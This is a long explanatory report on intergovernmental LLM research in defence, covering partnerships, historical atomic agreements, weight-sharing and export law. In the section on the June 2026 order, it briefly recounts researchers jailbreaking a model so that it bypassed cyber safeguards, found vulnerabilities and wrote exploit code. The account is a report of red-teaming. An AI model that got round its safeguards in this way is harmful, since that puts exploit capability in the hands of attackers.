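# Joint research between states on large language models in sensitive fields: precedents and risks

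## What joint research on language models between states involves

Joint research between states on language models is research or development that two or more governments direct, fund or supply together. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then adapted to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Defence ministries, intelligence services and national laboratories, like offices, want LLMs because a great deal of their work is reading and writing. Much of what they read is secret, which makes choosing a partner delicate.

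Governments have announced projects in this area since about 2023, but few of them build a language model. Companies hold most of the leading models, and many announced "AI partnerships" concern drones or vision models, which recognise objects in images. Secret programmes may well exist, but published documents describe only a handful of cases, and in several of these a state has teamed up with a company rather than another state.

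### The parts of a model, and who controls them

A finished LLM is a file of numbers called weights. To produce it, developers cut text into short pieces, give the model a passage and have it predict the next piece. A training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more likely. After trillions of pieces, the developers have a base model, a general model that others adapt to their own needs. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, might then fit it to the vocabulary and habits of a military staff.

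Training therefore takes data, computing power and skilled people, and produces weights. By a common rule of thumb, it takes six arithmetic operations per weight per piece of text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or about 6 × 10^24. One data-centre chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 500 years, and 6,000 such chips would take about a month. The resulting weights, at two bytes each, fill only 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

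Computing power is the easiest of these things to lend or withhold, because it sits in buildings and depends on chips that few firms make. The French armed forces run their own AI supercomputer, ASGARD, but two American firms provided the technology: Hewlett-Packard designed the machine and Nvidia supplied its chips, according to Ourahli and Mennesson's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). In July 2026 the Trump administration reportedly gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) faster access to advanced chips in return for its help in the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026).

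With weights, the decision is hard to undo. A partner who holds a copy can run and alter it indefinitely, and no later quarrel brings the copy back. An owner who dislikes that prospect can keep the file and let the partner send questions over a network, which amounts to lending the model. The borrower then depends on the owner's goodwill. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation, wanted models that ran entirely on its own premises for just this reason, as Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* recounts. (Mistral is a French AI company, and DSO's partner in building one.)

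A state can also send a partner copies of its data, or keep the data at home and let the partner train models inside the state's own system. AI companies mostly lack records of real operations. When Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency extended its work with Mistral to AI agents and drone navigation, the agency provided operational data and military problems to solve, while Mistral provided research skill and base models.

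Experts who work on joint research pass on know-how that the partner keeps even if their state later stops sending them. DSO's staff had trained their own models for years but had little large-scale experience with "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only some parts of the network work on each piece of text. Hai Leong Chieu, who leads DSO's LLM research, said that published research often lags behind what works in practice. The DSO and Mistral teams shared a development environment, and by Mistral's account the work also expanded what DSO can build alone. That account is a company's advertisement for its own product, but such a transfer of know-how is plausible.

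### Coordination and collaboration

Official statements tend to use "cooperation" for anything from shared views to joint laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. The statement did not require them to do any joint work. In collaboration, parties carry out work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested a model together.

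Scholars have not settled on these definitions, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but the distinction is useful in practice. Coordination can proceed without any data, weights or staff crossing a border, while collaboration usually moves at least one of them, so secrecy rules, export law and ownership start to matter. Some documents have elements of both, such as the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, which promises "co-developed models" but creates no legal obligations.

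### What makes a field sensitive

A field is sensitive when its research results bear directly on national security, as in defence, intelligence, cyber operations, cryptography, and nuclear, biological and chemical science. The inputs to the research can be as sensitive as the results. For example, two states might want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted cyber attacks could do to their power grids and networks. Bucknall and colleagues note that such a study may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, so each state would have to reveal its vulnerabilities to the other.

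The uses are often ordinary. Singapore's defence ministry and its agencies are developing models with Mistral (2026) to support decisions in areas such as mission planning, partly by fine-tuning the company's existing models. *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025) gives the purpose as helping commanders work through large amounts of data.

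In intelligence analysis, the obvious task for a language model is to condense many documents into one report. Singapore and France listed this task among the possible topics for a joint defence laboratory, according to MINDEF's *Singapore and France Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2023). The French armed forces ministry already has a general-purpose tool of this kind, GenIAI, on its secure internal network. Ourahli and Mennesson report that the platform has reached more than 100,000 users and offers translation, document synthesis and administrative help.

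In cyber security, LLMs can find flaws in program code, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police and other public-safety services, has worked with Mistral to develop a series of LLMs called Phoenix. It plans further specialised models with the company, including some for cyber security systems.

Public evidence is scarcest for weapons-related science. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, lists the Atomic Energy Commission among the public bodies that may use Mistral's models under a deal of January 2026. The commission's many tasks include designing France's nuclear warheads. Marchandon mentions no weapons task, and the commission could be using an LLM to write simulation code, search decades of technical papers or draft minutes.

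### Why states work together

States have traditionally done joint research to share the cost. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France, as cases in which even rivals pooled money and expertise. This reason applies only partly to language models, because private companies have already paid to train the leading ones, and a government can fine-tune one of those for a small fraction of what a new model would cost. Cost becomes a strong reason to collaborate when governments want a leading model that no company controls, which is the idea behind proposals for a jointly owned frontier model.

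Access to a partner's data is probably the more pressing reason at present. Britain has no recent equivalent of Ukraine's battlefield records. In August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. For language models, the missing data may be text in a particular language. DSO's model drew on text obtained through AI Singapore, a national research programme, and did well on tests in Southeast Asian languages.

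Armed forces that fight together also need equipment that works together, and the British and Ukrainian governments name interoperability with NATO as one of their aims. For older equipment, this meant matching radio frequencies and ammunition. Language models add a less familiar risk, which is that two headquarters may misunderstand each other because their models summarise the same report differently.

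States also work together because some dangers are beyond the control of any one state. A model released in one country is soon used in others, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) cites this spread of AI systems across borders and languages as the reason for an international network on how to test them. Rivals share this motive with allies, but they do not share the wish for common equipment.

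### Four kinds of programme

Programmes differ mainly in what the partners share. Some partners build a model together, and some give each other access to a dataset. Others run the same evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the most ambitious programmes, the partners would own the results jointly.

| Kind | What the partners do | Current example | Date | Is it about language models? |
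|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint building | Train or adapt a model together | Singapore's defence ministry and Mistral | Announced March 2025 | Yes, but one partner is a company |
| Data access | One partner opens its data to the other | Britain and Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs | 24 August 2026 | No: camera and infrared data |
| Joint testing | Run a shared evaluation | Third exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes | Results published 17 July 2025 | Yes: LLMs working as agents |
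| Joint ownership | Pay for and control a common project | None made public for an LLM; outside AI, ITER | ITER agreement signed 2006 | No |

Only the testing row shows several governments working together on language models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) records that bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part in the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) gives the date of the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review from November, found only three published exercises by the network and none after July 2025.

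The British-Ukrainian deal, which has little to do with text, is more typical of what governments call an AI partnership. The Jerusalem Post describes a platform built around 5 million annotated battlefield images. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites Ukrainian defence ministry figures that a detection system trained on the platform processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and spots 70% of targets in real time. Similarly, only one of the four research topics that MINDEF gave as examples for the Singapore-France laboratory concerned language, while the others concerned images or maps.

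The two kinds of model are becoming harder to tell apart. Singapore and Mistral's drone navigation project uses vision-language models, which combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language. A drone programme may therefore include a language model, and only a description of the system would show whether it does.

### Task Force Talon Synapse

Such descriptions are often missing. On 28 July 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced an agreement with the UAE to set up the first two-country task force for military uses of AI, called Talon Synapse. CENTCOM (2026) said that about 20 Americans and Emiratis with expertise in AI, data and cyber security would work in Abu Dhabi to integrate AI applications for supporting intelligence, protecting critical infrastructure and monitoring regional security.

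CENTCOM gave an approximate headcount but no information about data, computing power or weights. It also did not specify the type of model, the budget or who would own what the team produces. "Intelligence support" could mean an LLM that summarises intercepted messages or software that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures. The word "integrating" is perhaps the best clue, since a team of 20 is better suited to fitting existing products into military systems than to training a large model of its own.

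Past practice weakly suggests that the US-UAE task force may work on drones. Stassis (2026), in *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force*, mentions the UAE's earlier venture with the American company Anduril to produce autonomous drones. But CENTCOM can be explicit when it sets up a drone unit. Sixteen days later, CENTCOM (2026) announced a multinational task force called Falcon Strike and specified one-way attack drones that operate above, on and below the sea.

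The two governments announced the task force before signing the memorandum of understanding that would define it. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesperson, told DefenseScoop that the first step was to finalise the memorandum, which the two sides hoped to sign in the following weeks. A former senior defence official, who spoke anonymously, called the announcement "unusually broad" and wondered whether it was mainly a signal. The official thought such partnerships were promising in general, but wanted to know what information the partners could share, at what level of classification and with whose approval. The official also asked which networks the partners would use, how they would protect those networks from Iranian attack, and what the UAE would receive in return for its data.

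On 22 August, Ata still expected the launch "in the coming weeks" (*Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit*). By early December, there seem to have been no public reports of a launch or a signed memorandum.

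## The agreements between partners and how they end

A memorandum like the one the United States and the UAE had yet to sign must settle five things: what each partner contributes, who owns the results, who may pass them to third parties, what each partner may use them for, and how a partner leaves. Leaving is especially difficult to arrange for language models because a model, unlike the machinery in a joint factory, can be copied. After a dispute, both partners may hold the complete file, or one may hold it on a server while the other has nothing.

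### The British-Ukrainian declaration

Governments rarely publish the text of military AI agreements, but the UK government published its joint declaration with Ukraine on 24 August 2026. The declaration has a preamble, five short clauses and a closing sentence.

Under the preamble and the second clause, Ukraine contributes battlefield experience, and Britain contributes technology, industry and research. The work has three "pillars". Under the first, the two governments cooperate on co-developed models, secure routes for data and computing power, and joint assurance (checks that a system is safe and does what its makers intended). Under the second, companies develop products for military problems that the governments have agreed on. The third is academic research on subjects such as cyber security and synthetic data (artificial data that resembles real data). The text gives no sums, and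 neither government indicated what funding supports the work, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*.

In the third clause, on ownership, the parties promise to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data" and to safeguard intellectual property in line with national law. This works well for what each side already owned, but badly for a model they develop together. If British engineers fine-tuned a British base model on Ukrainian military reports, the new weights would depend on both, and nobody could extract the Ukrainian part and hand it back. Each government could claim the model as its own asset.

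The same clause is firmer about third parties. The two states will extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies "by mutual agreement", which implies that either can refuse. But the declaration does not define an output. The term presumably covers a model trained on Ukrainian data but not the data itself.

The first clause states the purpose as strengthening Ukraine's battlefield advantage and building AI-enabled armed forces, and it rules out no uses. One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases. In its announcement of the deal, the UK government suggests that airports, prisons and railways could also use the sensors later. A second project explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither is about language models, although the phrase "co-developed models" is broad enough to include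 them.

The fourth and fifth clauses put senior defence officials in charge and commit the partners to start with pilots, with "further arrangements" to follow within a few months. Neither clause covers withdrawal. Since the declaration is not legally binding, either government can stop taking part. If one did, it would be unclear whether British developers had to delete Ukrainian data, or whether Ukraine could go on using a model that Britain had helped to build. The further arrangements would be the natural place for terms on both points.

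### Looser and tighter arrangements among allies

Britain's other new partnership has even less in writing. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), that work had begun on an "AI and Autonomy partnership" with the United States. The announcement lists aims, such as protecting sea lanes and airspace, and names the bodies that will cooperate: the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It covers none of the five questions and does not mention language models.

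AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, takes a more practical approach. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI. Pillar II has its own exemption from most export licences and almost no common budget. David Nockels, the official in charge of Australia's share, explained the method in *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*. For the first large project, equipment for underwater drones, each country develops interchangeable payloads through its own defence programme and offers them for the other two to buy. Joint development comes only at a later stage.

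This arrangement avoids most disputes about ownership because the partners own little jointly in the first stage. A country that left would take its own designs with it, and the others would lose a supplier. The drawback may be slowness. The partners announced that first project in May 2026, nearly five years after founding AUKUS. *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that John Healey, then British defence secretary, admitted that "we talked too much and delivered too little". Nockels disputes the charge of slowness, arguing that much of the work is secret. The AI he could describe in public sorts sonar data on patrol aircraft and steers robots against amphibious landings. None of it is a language model, and making two language models compatible would be harder than giving drone payloads the same plug and dimensions.

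Only one legislative proposal for such cooperation named language models. In November 2023 two members of the US House of Representatives, Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna, introduced H.R. 6425, a bill to create a working group on AI for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the three AUKUS states with Canada and New Zealand. Under the bill, reproduced in the AGORA database as *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023), the group was to compare the members' AI systems for defence and intelligence, "such as large language models", and to test systems on combined secret and non-secret data. The bill partly addressed ownership by requiring the US defence secretary to "seek to ensure" that each country alone controlled the export of any knowledge it produced.

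The bill did not become law, but Congress put most of its content into the annual defence act, which the president signed on 23 December 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087* shows that the act opens the group to any ally or partner that the defence secretary chooses, not just the Five Eyes. The act keeps the bill's export clause and closing date of 30 September 2028, but drops the mention of language models and the intelligence agencies' part in the work.

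The secretary had 90 days to set up the group or designate an existing one, which made the deadline 23 March 2025. There seems to be no public evidence that the secretary did either. H.R. 6425 would have required a plan and regular reports to Congress, but the enacted section requires neither, so a working group could exist with little public record.

### The wartime atomic partnership

None of these AI arrangements is old enough to have ended badly. The Anglo-American atomic partnership is, and its documents are now open.

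In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a British scientist, led a mission to Washington to hand over military secrets, most importantly the cavity magnetron, which made compact radar possible. Britain set no firm conditions because it needed American factories. John Cockcroft, a physicist on the mission, briefed the Americans on British atomic research and found that their effort was smaller and less advanced. When American officials proposed a combined project in August 1941, the British did not reply. They put off another approach that November, citing doubts about American security.

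Within two years, the United States was building enormous plants that Britain could not afford in wartime, and American officials had begun to restrict what they told the British. Churchill now needed an agreement more than Roosevelt did, and the terms of the *Quebec Agreement* reflect this. The two leaders signed it on 19 August 1943 to govern work on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb.

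In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Neither would give information about it to third parties unless both agreed. Churchill accepted whatever terms the American president considered fair for post-war industry. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme and settle disputes.

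The rules for sharing information had three levels. Committee members and their advisers would exchange everything. Scientists in the two countries would exchange information fully if they worked on the same part of the project. The committee would approve arrangements for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants case by case. In practice, this gave the Americans the most control over the knowledge Britain most lacked.

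The agreement contained no end date and no procedure for leaving. Its stated purpose was to complete the project as early as possible, and by August 1945 the partners had done that. Churchill had seen the gap, and in September 1944 he and Roosevelt initialled a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, saying that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". But when Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. The secretary of war had to ask the British for one, and *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* is the covering letter for the photograph of the note that Churchill sent him.

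### Why the promises did not bind Congress

In November 1945 President Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months the signatories disagreed about what it meant. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, wanted help with a plutonium production plant, and argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war on the understanding that it would share the results. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that he would not have signed if he had understood it to include the design and operation of plants. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, summarises the exchange in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

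Britain still kept to the clause on third parties when it no longer received the information it wanted. While these talks were under way, Attlee told the prime ministers of the Dominions that much of Britain's atomic information came from American and Canadian sources, so Britain could use it only in agreement with both countries (DFAT, *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*).

Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, which barred exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. An American scientist who passed such data to a British former colleague, intending to give Britain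 an advantage, risked up to twenty years in prison.

An American president can make agreements with other governments on his own authority, but he cannot stop Congress from passing a law that contradicts them. The British parliament's treaty database lists the Quebec Agreement as a bilateral treaty, in force from the day of signature (UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943)), but the Senate never approved it as a treaty. The McMahon Act gave international arrangements priority over its own rules only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress", which excluded the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements. Senate approval would have given Britain only limited protection, because in American domestic law a later statute also overrides an earlier treaty.

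Secrecy made things worse. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to an article on the website of the International Churchill Society (2013), so its members had passed the act without knowing that it would break the agreement. Disclosure might have saved part of the partnership, but when Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned of the terms, they were "very disturbed" that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon and pressed for an end to that right, as Arneson recalled in an annex to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

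In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London believed the United States had not kept to the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* records the ambassador's reply that the law restricted what his government could do.

### What brought cooperation back

Britain could bargain with uranium ore. Under an interim deal of July 1946, it split new ore equally with the United States. Arneson records that Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Under a "modus vivendi", or working arrangement, agreed in January 1948, the United States received most of the available ore and Britain gave up its veto over the bomb. In return, Britain obtained exchanges of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly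 than the British wanted. The ore was weak leverage because Britain could trade its surplus only once.

The veto had a sequel in December 1950, during the Korean War, when Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. His officials then persuaded him to correct the statement and asked the British to strike it from the minutes. Jessup noted that the British deleted the passage from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but left it in their own files.

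Meanwhile Britain built its own bomb. According to Arneson's chronology, the British had decided on their own production programme before Congress passed the McMahon Act, though popular accounts tend to present the British bomb as a result of the act. The act did make the programme slower and more expensive. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

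Congress loosened American restrictions on sharing atomic information in steps. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the existing law to let the government communicate some restricted data to other nations if the president approved. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and amended it in 1958 to permit exchanges on weapon design with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed an agreement on 3 July that year, commonly known as the Mutual Defence Agreement. Its full text in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), is far more careful than the Quebec agreement.

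| Question | Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| What do partners contribute? | Scientific information; details of large plants case by case | Information on weapon design; from the US, also a submarine reactor and fuel for ten years |
| Who owns the results? | The US president decides Britain's share of commercial benefits | Detailed rules on patents, with licences that neither side can revoke |
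| Who may tell third parties? | Neither side without the other's consent | Generally, only with consent from the side that supplied the secret |
| What may they use them for? | No use of the bomb against others without consent | Defence plans in the interests of both countries |
| How does a partner leave? | No clause | Either can end the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, with a year's notice |

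Even under this agreement, each side would supply information or equipment only if it judged that doing so promoted its own security without unreasonable risk. The agreement has been amended many times but is still in force. American law still forbids the exchange of restricted data, with listed exceptions, as the current text on govinfo shows.

Britain's bomb and Sputnik both helped restore the partnership, and one case cannot separate their effects. The agreement's preamble cites the "substantial progress" of both countries in atomic weapons, and the amended law made such progress a condition. A partner with its own bomb had information to offer, and refusing to help it no longer prevented proliferation. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, a month before the British hydrogen bomb test, also made Washington keener to pool scientific effort with its allies. France tested a bomb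 in 1960 and received no comparable agreement, so having a bomb was evidently not enough.

It seems clear that the new promise lasted because Congress had changed the law first. The same would apply to an American promise to share a language model or its updates. If it rested only on a president's signature, Congress could override it, and a later president might interpret it as narrowly as Truman interpreted his own.

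### A copy of the weights or access to a server

Dependence on American technology worries people in London again. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let the supplier disable a system from abroad. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that using the most advanced American defence technology weakens British sovereignty, but that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the alliance.

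The owner of a foreign server can cut off a partner's access to a language model by closing its account, without any special switch. The partner also loses any fine-tuned version on the same server. A partner with a copy of the weights on its own machines is much safer, but the program that runs them could contain a licence check that needs the supplier's approval. The copy is therefore a safeguard only if the partner can run it offline with software it controls.

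Running a copy takes modest equipment. The model with 70 billion weights described earlier fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more realistically four or eight to leave room for long documents and several users. A ministry with tens of thousands of staff would need many more, and the largest models are several times bigger, but both would still need far fewer than the thousands of chips required for training.

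The partner can also continue to adapt the model. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fine-tuning on another billion pieces of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 4 × 10^20 operations. One chip would need 12 days for this at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 500 years for the original training. In practice, engineers would spread the job over a dozen or more chips to have enough memory, and would finish in about a day.

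But a copy becomes outdated. It contains nothing about events after its training, though the partner can partly remedy this by giving it new documents to read. Better reasoning requires a new base model, which a partner cut off from the supplier must train itself or get from another source. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that translates routine messages may be good enough for years, whereas one that looks for flaws in software could fall behind within months if attackers have newer models.

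Chips wear out too, and a supplier state that stops sending updates may also stop selling replacements. The partner's least visible loss is the supplier's engineers. If they did all the fine-tuning, the partner may own a model that its own staff can run but not improve.

In 1958 the United States agreed to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant with spare parts, along with the secret information needed to design, manufacture and operate it. Britain installed the plant in its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, and put a British-built reactor in the next class. If it had bought only the plant, it would have needed the Americans again for the second submarine. For a language model, the equivalent of that information would be the training code, the instructions for preparing data and some months of joint work with the people who wrote them.

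Suppliers have good reason not to hand over their best models, because they could not take them back. A weaker partner's likely options are therefore to use the best model on someone else's server or to run an older one on its own. It can do both, using the server in ordinary times and keeping the older model in reserve.

Britain is moving in roughly this direction. In *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2 December 2026), the Cabinet Office announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite for software that lets the armed forces switch AI models without replacing the underlying systems. A second contract, worth £2 million, will give the government access on computers in Britain to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The first contract helps if one company withdraws its model, but it helps less if a foreign government restricts every company under its jurisdiction.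 The downloaded models would matter more in that case. Neither contract covers the supply of chips.

An agreement could reduce the risk further by borrowing from the patent rules of 1958, which let a partner that left the exchange keep its irrevocable licences. A partner in a language model project could likewise ask for the right to keep running and fine-tuning its copy after the agreement ends. Without such a clause, the supplier could demand that the partner delete its copy, and a partner that complied would be no better off than one that had lost server access.

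## Export controls and nationality rules

A supplier that agrees by contract to give a partner a permanent copy of a model may still need its own government's permission to hand it over. Export law can also require permission for what a foreign colleague sees or hears inside the supplier's laboratory. Before 2026, these rules affected AI mainly through chip sales. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to bar all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two commercial LLMs.

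### Military and dual-use lists

Most states that export advanced technology keep two control lists. The military list covers weapons, other equipment designed for armed forces, and the technical information needed to make or use them. The dual-use list covers items with both peaceful and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption and some chips. In the United States, the State Department administers the military list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department administers the dual-use list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Military items normally need a licence for any destination. Whether a dual-use item needs one depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use.

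An LLM that drafts memos and writes code is at most a dual-use item, but fine-tuning may change that. If engineers train it on a missile's design documents, someone may be able to extract controlled details from the new weights, so a cautious lawyer would treat the weights as military technical data. The arms rules also cover "defence services", such as training foreigners to develop or use a military item. An American who helps an allied team adapt a model for that missile could therefore need approval, even if anyone can download the base model.

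In June 2026, no entry on the American dual-use list restricted LLMs in practice. The Biden administration had written an entry covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would need. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry as merely unenforced.

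The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. This is faster than using a list. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### What counts as an export

Under the dual-use rules, sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States is an export, whether someone emails a file of weights to London or carries it there on a drive.

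Under American dual-use rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. American permanent residents do not count as foreign. A release can be spoken, so a whiteboard explanation that reveals controlled technology may need a licence. The arms rules are stricter, because they count every citizenship the person has ever held. A release to a British engineer who was born an Iranian citizen is therefore an export to Britain under the dual-use rules, but to both Britain and Iran under the arms rules.

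Commerce explained in 2016 that letting a foreigner see an item briefly, or have theoretical access to technology, is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The rules also distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. Giving a foreign colleague object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. Weights fit neither category well, since people cannot read them, but they are the working part of the model. Harvard Law Review considers access to weights probably a release, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

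A remote query is much harder to classify, because the weights stay on the company's server. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law was enough, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend those rules to foreign remote use of controlled technology.

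Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a user can ask it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the rules exempt object code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyber attacks. That seems plausible for particular answers, but it would hardly cover routine ones, such as the translation of a letter.

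The dual-use rules generally do not cover published software or research that a laboratory intends to publish without restriction. Partners can therefore avoid most of these problems by starting from an open-weight model, unless they fine-tune it on controlled data.

### A British researcher in an American laboratory

Suppose a British citizen on a temporary visa joins a joint programme in California to find software flaws, and the laboratory's base model is subject to a licence requirement like the one Commerce imposed by letter in June 2026. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer covered by the letter, all of which her project could involve: exports, transfers between foreign countries, transfers within one foreign country, and releases to foreign nationals.

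| Step | How the law may treat it | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| She sends questions to the model on the laboratory's server | Possibly a release | Disputed |
| She works directly with the weights | Deemed export to Britain | Probably |
| She reads the training code | Deemed export to Britain | Yes, if the source code is controlled |
| A colleague explains how to prepare the data | Deemed export to Britain | Only if the talk reveals controlled technology |
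| She fine-tunes the model | Not a transfer in itself | No, but the new weights probably remain controlled |
| She takes the new weights home or sends them to a British server | Export | Yes |
| Her British laboratory gives an Indian colleague the weights | Deemed reexport to India | Probably |
| The laboratory passes them to another British institute | Transfer within a country | Probably |
| The institute sends them to Australia | Reexport | Yes |

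If a researcher from Britain fine-tunes an American model in California, her permission to work on it there would not automatically let her take the fine-tuned weights home. She may have used British data and her own ideas, but nearly everything in the file comes from the American model, so American law would probably still apply to it in Britain and elsewhere. If the programme had fine-tuned the model for a weapon, she might need approval from the State Department instead of the Commerce Department.

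British law adds a further check when the weights leave Britain, if they are on a British control list. It is looser on transfers within the country, with no general deemed-export rule and restrictions mainly on technology that may be used for weapons of mass destruction.

A well-run programme would apply for the foreseeable licences before she arrived, naming the institutions and nationalities involved, but it could not apply for a licence that was not yet required.

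### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same language model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable, which blocked many requests related to cyber attacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to selected organisations that defend software and networks.

Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought the finding to the administration. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein cites, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*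 relays a similar account from an official who told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release.

The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national could receive either model, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. This was the first known use of American export law against a particular leading model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

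The law firm advised customers to check for indirect use of a model as well as direct logins. A company's internal software may send requests to a controlled model without its foreign staff or contractors knowing. A joint laboratory would have the same problem, since its shared tools could call a model that only half the team is allowed to use.

### The case for the order and the case against it

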